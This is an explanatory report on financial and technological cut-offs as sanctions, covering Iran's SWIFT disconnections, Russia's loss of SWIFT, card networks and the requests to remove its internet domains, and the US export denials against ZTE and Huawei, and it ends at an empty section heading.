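On 31 December 2011 President Obama signed a law aimed at foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. A bank that handled significant transactions, including payments for oil, could lose its US accounts unless its home country was substantially reducing its purchases of Iranian oil. On 23 January 2012 the EU agreed to stop buying Iranian oil and to end existing contracts by 1 July. It also froze the central bank's assets in Europe. European insurers covered most of the world's tankers, and from July they could no longer insure Iranian cargoes.

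Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. On the free market, a dollar cost about 12,000 rials in mid-2011 and more than 35,000 in October 2012. Annual inflation rose from about 21 percent in the Iranian year that ended in March 2012 to about 35 percent two years later.

Much of the fall in exports was unrelated to SWIFT. The EU embargo accounts for over two-fifths of it, because EU countries had been buying roughly 600,000 barrels a day and stopped. Most of the rest came from Asian customers, who cut their purchases to protect their own banks from the American penalties. Those who kept buying could pay into accounts that Iran held at banks in their countries.

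The exchange rate doesn't show a clear effect from the SWIFT disconnection either. The rial lost a good part of its value in the last months of 2011 and in January 2012, was fairly steady in the spring, and collapsed in September and October, after the oil embargo had taken effect. There was no obvious break in mid-March, when SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks. This is weak evidence, because traders knew about the campaign against SWIFT and could have sold rials in advance. Iran's government had also cut energy subsidies in late 2010 and let the money supply grow quickly, both of which pushed prices up. The disconnection probably made imports more expensive and made it harder for Iran to use the oil money it had earned abroad, but the national figures can't show by how much.

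Iran had partial substitutes within months. Turkey paid for Iranian gas in lira, and Iranian buyers used the lira to buy gold, which couriers took to Iran, often through Dubai. Turkey recorded about $6.5 billion in gold exports to Iran in 2012. India paid for some of its oil in rupees. To block such substitutes, the United States barred China's Bank of Kunlun in July 2012 from holding accounts at American banks, and a year later it began to penalise sales of gold to Iran. None of these channels replaced ordinary banking. For example, the rupees Iran held in Indian accounts could buy little except Indian goods.

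### The nuclear agreements and reconnection

Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013 after promising to seek relief from sanctions. That November Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and agreed to dilute or convert its more highly enriched stock. In return it received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue in instalments and some relief from sanctions on trade in petrochemicals, gold and cars. The EU's oil embargo and the SWIFT ban stayed in force.

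The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted inspections and tight limits on enrichment, gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, the other parties promised to lift nuclear-related sanctions, and the text specifically mentions SWIFT. After inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps in January 2016, the EU took many of the banks off its sanctions list and SWIFT reconnected them, nearly four years after cutting them off.

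The EU did this without suspending the messaging ban. Sanctio's *Council Regulation (EU) No 267/2012*, a summary of the regulation, marks the measures the EU suspended for the JCPOA, and the ban is not among them. The ban still applied to anyone on the EU's list, so relisting a bank would be enough to cut it off again.

Many European banks refused Iranian business even after reconnection. Most of the older American embargo remained, including the ban on clearing dollar payments for Iran. Bankers also remembered that BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank complained that the country had gained almost nothing from the agreement. Yet oil exports climbed back above 2 million barrels a day that year, and inflation fell below 10 percent. Oil sales recovered much faster than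 banking links, which suggests that the oil embargo and the threats to buyers had reduced sales more than the loss of SWIFT had.

### The second disconnection

President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, set out twelve demands for a new agreement, including that Iran end all uranium enrichment, stop developing missiles that could carry nuclear warheads and withdraw its support from armed groups across the Middle East.

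European governments opposed the withdrawal. In August the EU extended its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, to cover the new measures. The EU had not put the Iranian banks back on its own sanctions list, so European law did not require SWIFT to disconnect them. But on 2 November the US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, warned that SWIFT could face sanctions if it served designated Iranian banks. Three days later the Treasury designated 50 Iranian banks and subsidiaries, and SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks the same day. The banks had six months' warning, compared with weeks in 2012.

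SWIFT describes the suspension as a regrettable step "in the interest of the stability and integrity of the wider global financial system" and does not mention American sanctions. The blocking statute is probably why, since SWIFT could hardly say it was obeying the United States without admitting a breach of EU law. SWIFT's explanation is also hard to reconcile with its position that it has no authority to make sanctions decisions, because no government with direct authority over it had ordered the 2018 suspension. The United States did not legally control SWIFT, but got it to suspend the Iranian banks by threatening the people and banks that ran it.

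### How a secondary sanction reaches a foreign bank

This kind of threat works because a bank outside the United States normally settles dollar payments through a correspondent account at an American bank, and the US government can order American banks to close those accounts. National Law Review's *Treasury Expands Operation Economic Outcast Toolbox With Focus on Foreign Financial Institutions* describes the procedure. If the Treasury finds that a foreign bank has knowingly done sanctioned business, it can publish an order that puts strict conditions on the bank's American accounts, or it can prohibit the accounts and add the bank to a public list. Designation goes further and freezes the bank's American assets. The Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, FinCEN, has a separate power to close a bank's correspondent accounts without designating it.

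The Treasury seldom has to do any of this to large Western banks, which mostly refuse Iranian business out of the same caution that leads them to close small countries' accounts. A small bank with little dollar business has much less to lose. Bank of Kunlun kept handling Iranian payments after the United States cut it off in 2012, and China could route trade with Iran through it without putting its biggest banks at risk.

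### Why INSTEX handled almost nothing

France, Germany and Britain tried to preserve some trade with Iran through INSTEX, a company they set up in Paris in January 2019. It was meant to let European and Iranian firms trade without banks having to send payments to or from Iran. Suppose a French company sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran while a German company buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian grower. Through INSTEX, the German company would pay the French one in euros, and a partner company in Iran would arrange for the hospital to pay the grower in rials.

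The method's main practical weakness was that it required roughly balanced trade. Europe had mostly bought oil from Iran, and European refiners stopped buying when the American sanctions returned. EU imports from Iran fell from more than €9 billion in 2018 to less than €1 billion in 2019, which left few European importers whose payments INSTEX could redirect to exporters. Its founders could have let it handle oil or given it a large line of credit, but they limited it at first to food, medicine and medical equipment, and American law already exempted most of that trade from sanctions.

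Companies also had reason to stay away. In May 2019 a senior Treasury official warned INSTEX that it and its users could lose access to the American financial system. Government ownership might have made Washington reluctant to penalise INSTEX itself, but it did not protect a drug company with American customers. INSTEX completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods worth about €500,000, in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, decided to close it in March 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Iran had long complained that a channel without oil money was of little use to it. Both complaints may be fair, but Europe imported so little from Iran that INSTEX would have stayed small even with Iran's full cooperation.

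Iran's oil exports fell below 500,000 barrels a day for much of 2019 and 2020. They then recovered, mainly because small Chinese refineries, which were less concerned about American penalties, bought the oil at a discount and paid in yuan. China now takes roughly 90 percent of Iran's crude exports, according to Mondaq's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year after the American withdrawal and then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent typical of weapons. Talks on reviving the JCPOA failed in 2022.

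### From the return of UN sanctions to the war of 2026

The JCPOA included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. Any party could notify the UN Security Council of serious non-compliance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 267/2012 concerning restrictive measures against Iran* (2025) records that France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. The Security Council passed no resolution in time, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, although Russia and China called the procedure invalid.

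On 29 September 2025 the EU restored its own sanctions and again froze the assets of Iran's central bank, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025). The messaging ban applied again to the relisted banks. This probably made little practical difference, since SWIFT had suspended Iranian banks seven years earlier and SWIFT's own account mentions no new Iranian disconnection in 2025. But the renewed ban ended the disagreement between European and American law over whether SWIFT should serve them.

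The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, and the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The Treasury issued a temporary general licence for sales of Iranian oil. PYMNTS's *Banks Face Compliance-Related Headaches From Iran Deal* (2026) described the sudden reversal of decades of sanctions as a compliance problem for banks. Iranian business that a bank built up under a temporary waiver could become illegal again within weeks.

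Banks that had stayed cautious turned out to be right. The deal collapsed, the navy resumed its blockade after about a month, and the Treasury revoked the oil licence. Mondaq's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* (2026) reported that on 24 August the Treasury began a new campaign, Operation Economic Outcast, with nearly 60 designations and a threat of wider secondary sanctions. The Treasury also suspended licences that had allowed people to send personal remittances to Iran since 2012.

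Four days later the Treasury moved to cut off the Emirati branch of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state bank. Officials said the branch had used dollar accounts at three American banks to route as much as $1.8 billion for companies that might belong to Iranian networks. Mint's *How billions in Iranian money passes through US banks* reports that the Treasury had traced about $9 billion in Iranian funds through American banks in 2024. Iranian money was still reaching the dollar system six years after the second disconnection because front companies' payments looked like ordinary ones.

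The Treasury has been more careful with governments. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to sanction whole countries that kept trading with Iran, but acknowledged that doing this in full might "blow up the global financial system". China rejected the demand almost immediately, and two weeks into the campaign the United States had not carried out the threat. In November it sanctioned more than two dozen additional exchange houses, front companies and individuals. *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks*, a Treasury statement published in Eurasia Review, describes a system overseen by Iran's central bank, in which exchange houses and bank affiliates trade through thousands of front companies, mainly in Dubai and Hong Kong. It also claims that the middlemen steal from the state and increasingly fail to bring export earnings home. The Treasury has an interest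 in saying so, but a government that relies on secret intermediaries would have trouble preventing theft.

By late November consumer prices were 85.8 percent higher than a year earlier, and the dollar soon cost about three million rials, according to AFP's *'Break the blockade'*. Nobody can isolate the effect of financial exclusion in those numbers, because a war and a blockade were also under way. Iran was offering to reopen the strait if the United States ended the blockade and the war, lifted oil sanctions and released Iranian assets, with nuclear talks to come later. On 1 December Trump said the United States was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form", according to Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*.

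### Does the case show that cut-offs work?

The first round offers a serious argument that disconnection can work. Years of milder sanctions had not stopped Iran's enrichment, but within two years of losing SWIFT and much of its oil income, Iran accepted limits it had long refused. It then carried out its part of a detailed agreement and got its access back. Iran also wanted SWIFT named in the JCPOA, which suggests that the disconnection hurt.

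But Iran expanded its enrichment programme while the sanctions were at their height. Natanz, its main plant, went from about 9,000 installed centrifuges in February 2012 to more than 15,000 in November 2013. The United States also compromised, indicating in secret talks in Oman that Iran could keep a limited enrichment programme, which earlier American governments had rejected. Iran signed the interim deal without regaining access to SWIFT, in exchange mainly for some of its own oil money.

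The second round makes it harder to credit the disconnection itself with producing the earlier agreement. SWIFT again cut off Iranian banks, and Iran's oil exports fell further than they had in 2012, yet Iran expanded its nuclear programme and signed no new agreement. Supporters of the policy reply that it was never fairly tested, because the Biden administration enforced the oil sanctions less strictly and China's purchases recovered. That may explain some of Iran's resistance after 2021, but not its resistance in 2019 and 2020, when exports were at their lowest and Iran was already breaking the limits one after another. The memorandum of June 2026 is the nearest thing to a new agreement, and it followed air strikes and a naval blockade.

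Iran had less reason to settle the second time. In 2013 the demands were narrow enough to meet, and the governments that had imposed the sanctions were jointly offering to lift them. After 2018 the United States demanded changes to Iran's whole foreign policy. Iran had also kept an agreement and lost its access anyway, so it had little reason to believe another concession would bring lasting relief. Some supporters of the 2018 sanctions defend them instead as a way to leave Iran less money for weapons and allied militias. Lost oil revenue must have constrained that spending to some degree, but Iran still paid to enrich uranium to 60 percent.

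## Russia since 2022: banks, payment cards and the internet

Within three weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on the EU's orders, and Visa and Mastercard suspended their business in Russia. Ukraine also asked the organisations that coordinate internet names and addresses to withdraw Russia's, but they refused. The same war prompted each of these actions, so the differences in their results owe a good deal to who controlled each service and what Russia had prepared to replace it. National economic figures don't isolate the effects of these actions, because in the same weeks Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and restricted technology exports, and hundreds of foreign companies began to leave.

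### Which banks lost access to SWIFT

Britain and the United States pressed for a SWIFT ban, but some European governments resisted because they depended on Russian energy, according to LeapRate's *EU bans seven Russian banks from SWIFT*. They compromised by removing selected banks. A Council of the EU (2022) regulation of 1 March named Bank Otkritie, Bank Rossiya, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Sovcombank, the state development bank VEB, and VTB, Russia's second-largest bank. SWIFT confirmed that it would disconnect them on 12 March, according to TASS's *SWIFT will disconnect Russian banks under EU sanctions on March 12* (2022). The roughly ten-day delay gave customers time to wind down their business with these banks and move it to others.

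The EU spared the banks that handled energy payments. The most important were Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, which received payments for much of Europe's gas. The EU kept Gazprombank connected so that gas would keep flowing, but Russia soon used the bank to dictate how Europeans paid for it. On 31 March President Putin decreed that gas buyers in "unfriendly" countries must open accounts at Gazprombank, which would convert their euros into roubles. Poland and Bulgaria refused, and Gazprom stopped their gas in late April.

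In June 2022 the EU had SWIFT disconnect Sberbank, the agricultural lender Rosselkhozbank and Credit Bank of Moscow. The same sanctions package began an embargo on most Russian oil. Gazprombank still had access to SWIFT in March 2023, according to the list of sanctioned banks in Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch's *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (2024).

The EU then extended its restrictions to smaller banks. By July 2025 its messaging ban, which only stops a bank from using SWIFT, covered 23 banks. That month, EUbusiness reported, the EU added 22 more and turned the measure into a full transaction ban, which forbids European companies to deal with the banks at all.

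The 21st sanctions package, adopted on 23 July 2026, extended the transaction ban to 33 more Russian institutions and froze the assets of 94 banks and other large financial institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up Russian sanctions as largest listings package targets crypto, banks*. The European Commission (2026) said more than 100 Russian banks were under a transaction ban. The Commission has proposed removing about 60 more from SWIFT in a 22nd package, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports*.

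This gradual expansion let European companies keep paying for energy, but it gave Russian companies more than four years to adapt. Reuters' *EU targets Russian banks in new sanctions package over Ukraine war* (2026) reported that they had kept trading and making payments through small and regional banks and cryptocurrency networks. Crypto Valley Journal's *EU sanctions package targets crypto services of entire third countries* estimated that even after the July package, the EU had sanctioned only a little over half of the 213 Russian lenders with international connections.

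### What happened to euro payments

The best evidence on the bank removals comes from TARGET2, which was the euro area's system for settling large payments between banks until March 2023. Drott and colleagues, two of whom work at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had confidential records of individual payments. They picked out those to or from Russian banks and compared sanctioned banks with unsanctioned ones before and after each measure. In simplified form, they estimated

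payments of bank *b* on day *t* = exp(*β* × *S* + bank effect + day effect) × error,

where *S* is 1 if the bank is under sanctions that day and 0 if it isn't. The bank effect allows for lasting differences between banks, and the day effect for anything that hit all Russian banks at once, such as a fall in the rouble. A coefficient *β* translates into a change of *e*^*β* − 1. For incoming payments in 2022, *β* was −2.466, which means that sanctions reduced them by about 92 percent. The milder sanctions of 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, had reduced incoming payments by 59 percent and outgoing ones by 50 percent.

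Drott and colleagues also estimated the effect of each kind of sanction separately. They then repeated the exercise with each pair of accounts that had paid each other, instead of each bank's total. Converted into percentages, their estimates for 2022 are:

| Measure | Incoming, by bank | Outgoing, by bank | Incoming, by pair | Outgoing, by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sanctions together | −92% | −92% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
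| Ban on raising capital in the EU | −88% | −90% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Removal from SWIFT | More than −99.9% | More than −99.9% | −99.8% | −99.5% |
| Asset freeze | −99.2% | −99.3% | −97.9% | −99.6% |

The findings on SWIFT removal and asset freezes held in the second exercise, but the 92 percent average changed. The paper nonetheless describes its main findings as unchanged. The near-total fall after removal from SWIFT is the more reliable result.

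Removal from SWIFT may not have caused all of that fall. Of the ten banks removed in 2022, the EU had already frozen the assets of three, and it froze those of another four less than four weeks after their removal. By March 2023, Rosselkhozbank was the only one of the ten without an asset freeze. The United States had also blocked all seven banks in the first group before SWIFT disconnected them. This may help explain why payments fell by about 99 percent between the announcement and the disconnection. Banks were probably dropping customers that had become dangerous to serve, whether or not SWIFT would still carry the messages.

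Payments at sanctioned banks can also fall by more than the total crossing the border, because companies can switch banks. If a company moves €1 million of business from VTB to a regional bank, VTB's payments fall and the regional bank's rise, so comparing the two shows a large effect although the total is unchanged. To look for such switching, Drott and colleagues compared unsanctioned Russian banks with banks in other countries. They found no clear difference from banks in Armenia, Georgia or Kazakhstan, which suggests little switching within TARGET2. Relative to Chinese banks, however, the unsanctioned Russian banks' incoming payments fell by about half. Some business may have moved to China, though Chinese banks could also have gained for reasons unrelated to Russia.

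Payments outside TARGET2 don't appear in the data, and Bundesbank's *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia* (2023) cautions that the study did not investigate evasion. Bandyopadhyay and Heywood (2024) studied the cross-border transactions of people and companies that governments sanctioned after the invasion. Banks in their sample greatly reduced these payments but did not stop them. The two researchers found that exemptions for oil and gas made a significant difference, and they saw signs that some payments had shifted to other routes.

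### SPFS, CIPS and payments through third countries

Russia's central bank began building its own messaging network for banks, SPFS, in 2014, when Western politicians first discussed removing Russia from SWIFT. SPFS let banks cut off from SWIFT exchange messages with every other bank in Russia, and from October 2023 the central bank required banks to use Russian systems for domestic transfers. SPFS has been much less useful abroad. The number of foreign members rose from about 50 in spring 2022 to roughly 175 by early 2025, still a tiny fraction of SWIFT's membership. These members can receive messages from Russia but may be unwilling to make the payments.

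Western governments have made joining SPFS riskier. In June 2024 the EU forbade its own banks abroad to connect to it, and that November the US Treasury warned foreign banks that joining could lead to sanctions. In its July 2026 sanctions package, the EU banned dealings with a Kyrgyz bank linked to SPFS and with three other non-Russian banks that it accused of helping Russia evade sanctions.

CIPS, a Chinese system that opened in 2015, is far larger. It settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages about them. It handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, up from 97 trillion in 2022. Those totals are worldwide, and most of the growth may have nothing to do with Russia. CIPS handled only about 8 million payments in all of 2024, whereas SWIFT carried around 50 million messages a day. Many banks that use CIPS indirectly still send their instructions over SWIFT. Chinese banks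 that use CIPS can also still refuse Russian customers.

American threats made many foreign banks refuse Russian payments. In December 2023 President Biden authorised secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's defence industry. Chinese banks began to delay or return payments from Russia, including some for ordinary goods, because a bank can't easily tell which machine parts will end up in a weapons factory. In March 2024 Chinese exports to Russia fell below their level of a year earlier for the first time since 2022. Trade recovered as Russian importers turned to small Chinese banks near the border and to payment agents in places such as Kyrgyzstan, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, which charged a commission of several percent on some transactions.

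Russia also moved much of its trade out of Western currencies. Russian exporters received dollars and euros for more than four-fifths of their exports in early 2022 and less than a fifth in 2024, according to the Russian central bank. This protects Russian companies from banks in New York and Frankfurt but leaves them dependent on banks in China. China could apply similar pressure to Russia, although it has shown little wish to do so.

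### Why Russian cards kept working at home

Visa and Mastercard announced on 5 March 2022 that they would suspend operations in Russia. Sanctions already required them to block cards from certain banks, but no government had ordered them to leave Russia entirely. President Zelensky had asked American lawmakers that day to press for their withdrawal. Each company earned about 4 percent of its net revenue from business connected with Russia, so leaving reduced their revenue but did not threaten their survival. From 10 March, cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad and foreign cards stopped working in Russia. Neither company said what Russia would have to do before it would return.

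After Visa and Mastercard left Russia, people there could still pay with the same cards inside the country. When a shopper in Moscow pays by card, the shop's bank asks the shopper's bank to approve the payment. Visa or Mastercard once carried that request, but since 2015 Russian law has required domestic requests to go through the National Payment Card System, which the central bank owns. The two banks settle through accounts at the central bank, so neither step needed Visa or Mastercard. Russian banks also let customers keep using cards past the printed expiry date. A Russian Visa card no longer worked in Paris, because the French shop's bank would send its request to Visa, which had stopped passing requests on to Russia.

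Russia built its national card payment system because of an earlier and much smaller cut-off. In March 2014 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea. Within weeks, parliament passed a law creating the system and threatened foreign card companies with large security deposits. Visa and Mastercard avoided the worst of these by agreeing to move their processing of payments within Russia to the new system. Most of this took about a year. The central bank introduced its own card, Mir, in December 2015, and the government then required public employees and most pensioners to receive their pay and pensions on it. Mir accounted for about a quarter of domestic card spending in 2021 and more than half in 2023.

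This is the clearest example so far of a limited cut-off making a later, broader one less effective. Russia had eight years between the two to prepare and needed only one or two. It could also legally require its banks to switch together, which avoided the usual difficulty of persuading users to leave an established network.

Russia had no such power over banks elsewhere. Several countries popular with Russian tourists accepted Mir at first. In September 2022 the US Treasury warned foreign banks about new agreements with Mir's operator, and five Turkish banks, three of them state-owned, stopped accepting the card within about two weeks. The Treasury sanctioned the operator in February 2024, and banks in Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan then restricted Mir.

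### Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia's internet domains

When someone types a web address ending in .ru, their computer looks up the numerical address behind it. The lookup begins with the root zone, a public file that lists every top-level domain, such as .ru or .com, and the servers responsible for each. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates that file. RIPE NCC, based in Amsterdam, keeps the register of numerical addresses for networks in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia.

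Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains .ru and .рф and the old Soviet domain .su in a letter that it received on 28 February 2022. He also asked ICANN to help revoke the certificates that browsers use to verify websites under those domains, and to shut down four servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg that hold copies of the root zone. Fedorov argued that Russian websites were spreading propaganda and that Russian attacks on Ukrainian networks were preventing citizens and the government from communicating. He said he would separately ask RIPE NCC to withdraw the numerical addresses of all its Russian members.

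ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby (2022), refused two days later. He said that ICANN does not issue certificates and that independent operators run the root servers. He refused to remove the domains on policy grounds, because ICANN acts on requests from within the country concerned and its rules do not let it remove a domain because another country asks. InternetNews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022) quotes his warning that changing this would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system. Marby also wrote that ICANN has "no sanction-levying authority", according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain*. Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space* found no case of a country losing its domain because of a war.

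RIPE NCC (2022) refused on 10 March to delete Russian entries from its register of internet addresses. It condemned the attack on Ukraine but said that neither its members' policies nor Dutch law allowed it to act alone. It also doubted that deletion would work. Network operators consult the register but decide for themselves where to send traffic, so the immediate effect would probably have been small. Deletion would also have made it harder for operators, including those defending Ukraine, to see where traffic came from. RIPE NCC promised its Ukrainian members that they would not lose their addresses over unpaid bills.

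Government sanctions still constrain RIPE NCC. When it learned that two members in Iran and one in Syria were probably on the EU's sanctions list, it stopped processing their requests but let them keep their IP addresses, according to its message to members. It also asked the Dutch government for a permanent exemption from EU sanctions.

### The proposal for narrow blocklists

In *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*, Groothuis, Woodcock and colleagues (2022) argued that the internet community should not refuse every sanction. They agreed that disconnecting a whole population was wrong, because it leaves people with only the information their government provides, but thought the community could target Russia's military and propaganda agencies. The signatories were network engineers, internet officials and politicians, including a serving ICANN director, ICANN's founding president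 and a member of RIPE NCC's board.

They first explained why Ukraine's own requests would fail. Removing .ru would mainly affect civilians, while military networks probably didn't depend on outside servers to look up names. Russia could also set up a rival root zone, and other countries might follow. Hundreds of organisations can issue replacements for revoked certificates, anyone can copy the root zone onto a new server, and a network that loses its registered addresses can keep using them.

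Groothuis and colleagues identified one measure that could work quickly and precisely. Many large networks automatically check signed records to confirm that a route to a group of addresses is genuine. If the registries altered the records for Russian military networks, the networks that run these checks would reject the routes. The group rejected the idea because operators adopted the system for security, and some might abandon it if registries began using it for sanctions, which would leave everyone more exposed to attack.

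They proposed voluntary blocklists instead. An open committee would assess violations of international norms and publish lists of internet addresses and domain names. It would act by consensus. Each network operator could decide whether to block the listed entries, as operators already do with shared lists against spam and malicious software. Removing an entry would be as easy as adding one. Bill Woodcock (2022), in *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, expected the lists to be empty 99 percent of the time.

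Critics doubted that a blocklist like those used against spam could settle political questions. On a mailing list for Internet Society chapters, Põder (2022) objected in *Another proposal for "multistakeholder imposition of Internet sanctions" from Brussels/Hague* that fighting spam differs from fighting propaganda or imposing economic sanctions. Crépin-Leblond (2022) replied in the same discussion that any such blocklist would fragment the internet. In *Censorship*, Mallory Knodel (2022) warned of effects in other political forums and argued that the dispute itself proved there was no consensus.

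Nearly all network operators agree that spam is unwanted, but they would disagree about which governments' armies deserve to be blocked. Requiring consensus guards against abuse, but it would also make the committee slow or inactive in most wars. Because the list is voluntary, a target can also still send traffic through networks that don't subscribe. Even so, the risk of fragmenting the internet is a weaker objection to blocking a few dozen military addresses than to removing .ru.

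Russia's restrictions on its own internet strengthened the case against a general disconnection. It had passed a law in 2019 to make its part of the internet able to operate separately, and it blocked Facebook and Twitter on 4 March 2022. Six days later, civil society organisations told President Biden in a letter published by Access Now (2022) that cutting Russians off would hurt people organising against the war or reporting on it. In April the US Treasury issued a general licence permitting many communications services in Russia despite the sanctions. Cogent and Lumen, two American companies that carry long-distance internet traffic, had stopped serving Russian networks in March, but other carriers took over and most Russians stayed online.

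SWIFT and ICANN both describe themselves as neutral, but SWIFT disconnected Russian banks while ICANN left Russia's domains alone. The EU had legally ordered SWIFT to act, and neither American nor European authorities gave ICANN such an order. When the EU wanted to restrict the internet, it acted through companies under its own jurisdiction. In March 2022 it had them block the websites of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik within Europe. IGF's *Internet sanctions* (2022) presents this as a possible shift towards control by governments.

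### Whether Russia changed its conduct

Russia did not end the war. In July 2026, *21st package of sanctions*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), still described Russian strikes on Ukrainian energy, water and health facilities. In October EU ministers added about 1,600 people and organisations to the sanctions list, more than half of them linked to ballistic missile production, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026).

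The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said the October listings would make weapons "significantly harder, slower and more expensive" to produce, which is a different goal from making Russia withdraw. The payment restrictions may have hindered weapons production by delaying imports and adding commissions, but nobody has shown how many fewer weapons Russia built because its banks lost SWIFT. Still, Russia's economy shrank by less than 2 percent in 2022 and grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years, helped first by high energy income and then by military spending.

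Russia wants some of the lost access back. In July 2023 it withdrew from an agreement that had let Ukraine export grain through the Black Sea, and one of its complaints was that Rosselkhozbank remained cut off from SWIFT. In March 2025 it made the bank's reconnection a condition for a truce at sea. The EU refused, saying Russia would first have to withdraw its forces from Ukraine. Trading reconnection for the truce might have brought a limited concession, but it would also have restored a payment channel while the war continued, with no assurance that Russia would keep to the truce.

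## ZTE and Huawei: two companies denied American chips

ZTE and Huawei are Chinese makers of telephone networks and smartphones, and both relied heavily on American technology. In April 2018 the US government barred ZTE from receiving any American-controlled goods, and within weeks the company halted its main operations. It regained its supplies by July, after paying $1 billion and replacing its leadership. The government restricted Huawei's access to American technology in May 2019 and tightened the restrictions in 2020. Huawei lost most of its phone business but never settled, and in 2023 it began selling phones with advanced chips made in China.

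### How a denial order and the Entity List work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls. A chip made in Texas remains subject to these controls after a distributor in Singapore buys it. The controls also cover a foreign product if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent if it is going to an embargoed country such as Iran. Most sales of ordinary items can be made without a licence unless the customer is named in a denial order or on the Entity List.

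A denial order is a punishment for breaking the export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's assistant secretary for export enforcement issues these orders (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018). The bureau's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* barred ZTE from buying, receiving or using controlled items from the United States, and from applying for a licence to do so. It also barred everyone else from supplying ZTE with controlled items, financing its purchases of them, or installing, maintaining, repairing, modifying or testing the American equipment it already owned.

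The Entity List leaves more room for exceptions. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company if it has reason to believe that the company's activities threaten American security or foreign policy, without first proving a violation. Suppliers then need a licence for each sale of controlled items, and the company's entry states how officials will treat applications. Officials can refuse nearly all of them or allow sales of older technology, and they can change this policy without removing the company from the list.

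Neither tool originally covered a chip made abroad without American parts. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap for some listed companies. Suppose a Chinese company designs a phone chip with American software, and a factory in Taiwan makes it with American machines. Under the rule, the chip counts as a product of that American technology, so the factory needs an American licence to deliver it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes several such rules, each limited to particular combinations of items, destinations, users and uses. Since almost every advanced chip factory had some American machines, a rule of this kind could cover most of the world's supply.

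### ZTE's violations and the settlement of 2017

From 2010 to 2016, ZTE conspired to evade the American embargo on Iran and build large telecommunications networks there with American equipment, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017). The contracts and sales were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. ZTE also sent 283 shipments of controlled items to North Korea.

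American investigators began investigating ZTE in 2012, after press reports about its Iranian business. ZTE slowed its shipments, but in November 2013 its senior managers planned to resume them during the investigation. In early 2016 a team of 13 employees destroyed or altered records of the Iranian sales and deleted its own emails every night. Each member had to sign a confidentiality agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, about $150,000.

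The Commerce Department put ZTE on the Entity List on 7 March 2016. It cited two internal ZTE documents, one of which proposed using shell companies to get American goods to Iran. The listing did little damage, because within three weeks the department issued a temporary general licence that let suppliers keep selling while ZTE cooperated.

In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations, 96 of them for obstructing the investigation, and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. It had to pay $892 million, and the other $300 million would fall due only if it broke the terms of a seven-year probation. The bureau also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it as long as ZTE kept to those terms. Because ZTE had agreed to this arrangement in advance, the bureau could later cut it off without bringing a new case.

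### The false letters and the denial order

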